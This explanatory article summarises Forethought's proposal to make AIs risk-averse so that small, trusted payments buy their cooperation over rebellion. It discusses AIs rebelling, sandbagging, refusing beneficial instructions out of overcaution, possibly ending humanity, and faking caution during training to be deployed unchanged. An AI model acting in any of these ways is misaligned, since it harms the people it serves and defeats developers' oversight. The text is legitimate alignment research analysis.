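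The level of risk aversion, a, doesn't have to be exact. If a is above about 0.07, an AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. An AI with a = 0.000001 is nearly risk-neutral about small sums and would take the $100 gamble over the sure $40. But it would still cooperate for about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might be affordable if the AI is very capable.

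Forethought argues that risk-averse AIs could still do useful work. Hedge funds, for example, employ traders who are careful with their own money, and design bonuses that make them bolder with the fund's. Payment might also stop an AI from deliberately underperforming. If doing a verifiable task would lower an AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, an AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of a = 0.01 would still do it for $1.99.

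### Objections to risk-averse AIs

The most obvious limit, shown in the table, is that an AI more confident of winning than of being paid will rebel whatever it is offered. Forethought accepts this and hopes instead to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which people could pay to reveal their real goals and help align their successors. These deals depend on trust, but developers control nearly everything an AI sees, so a promise of payment is hard for it to verify. Forethought suggests building a public record of payments and setting up channels in which nobody ever makes a false offer.

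If small payments can buy an AI's cooperation, criminals or other AIs might try to outbid its developer. Forethought replies that a larger offer can't make up for a lack of trust. An AI that thinks its developer is 51% likely to pay it $394 would refuse an outsider's offer of the whole universe if it thinks the outsider is at most 50% likely to deliver. This reply depends on the developer having a better reputation than the outsider.

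Paying an AI also gives it resources and encourages it to want more. Forethought answers that the sums are tiny compared with the power AIs will probably have anyway as managers and advisers. Almost any goal gives an AI some reason to acquire resources, so training may produce that desire whether or not developers pay.

A risk-averse AI that cares about human welfare poses a more serious problem. If its aversion to gambles over resources carries over to welfare, it might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny added risk of a hellish future. It might even try to end humanity to rule that future out, which would put Pettigrew's argument into practice. Forethought's partial answer is that the AI could use its pay to make a catastrophe slightly less bad, and that its utility function gives this almost as much value as preventing one. If the AI is 90% sure it can do this, it will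 follow instructions that multiply the risk of catastrophe by up to about ten. It would need to be 99.9% sure to follow an instruction that raises the risk from one in a million to one in a thousand.

Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximizing welfare. Such risk aversion fits better with the goal of following instructions within fixed limits, which is roughly how Forethought describes the aims of current AI companies. For an AI with that goal, a catastrophe would be a flagrant breach of its instructions or limits, so complying with them would be the surest way to avoid one.

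A capable AI might also decide that its risk aversion is foolish. Most people would consider it absurd to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe, but the preference is consistent because the AI maximizes expected utility and so satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Many risk-averse people would accept a favorable gamble if they could repeat it often enough, and many copies of an AI might reason the same way. With this utility function, however, an AI that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects the whole set.

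### Whether training can produce it

Developers could state the desired risk attitude in the documents that describe how a model should behave, and train the model on them. They could also have it answer hypothetical questions about gambles, or offer it real ones and let it spend the winnings. Forethought expects this to be easier than teaching a model to follow instructions faithfully, because anyone can calculate which gamble has the higher expected utility. An AI with this utility function makes the same choices however rich it is, so trainers don't need to know what it thinks it already owns.

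Some evidence suggests that language models learn such preferences readily. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on only 32 examples of cautious choices between gambles. The model then made cautious choices and described itself as risk-averse. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that character training, which teaches a model a described personality, can produce risk aversion in situations unlike those in training. The experiments used Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. The amount of training text mattered far more than any other factor the researchers varied. The experiments do not establish whether the resulting preferences are consistent enough for anyone to buy the models' cooperation.

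The training could also have side effects. Other researchers have found that teaching a model to write insecure code can make it deceptive and hostile in general. Similarly, a model that learns to avoid gambles might become timid or easily satisfied in other ways. Forethought recommends testing for this and, if necessary, adding examples of admirable cautious characters to the training text.

The hardest part is getting risk aversion learned at small stakes to hold at enormous ones. Forethought proposes training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. Its early experiments found that risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over substantially, though imperfectly, to hypothetical choices with astronomical stakes. But nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over the world. An AI that already wants vast resources could also give cautious answers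 throughout training so that developers deploy it unchanged. Forethought hopes to instill risk aversion early, before a model understands its situation well enough to deceive developers in this way.
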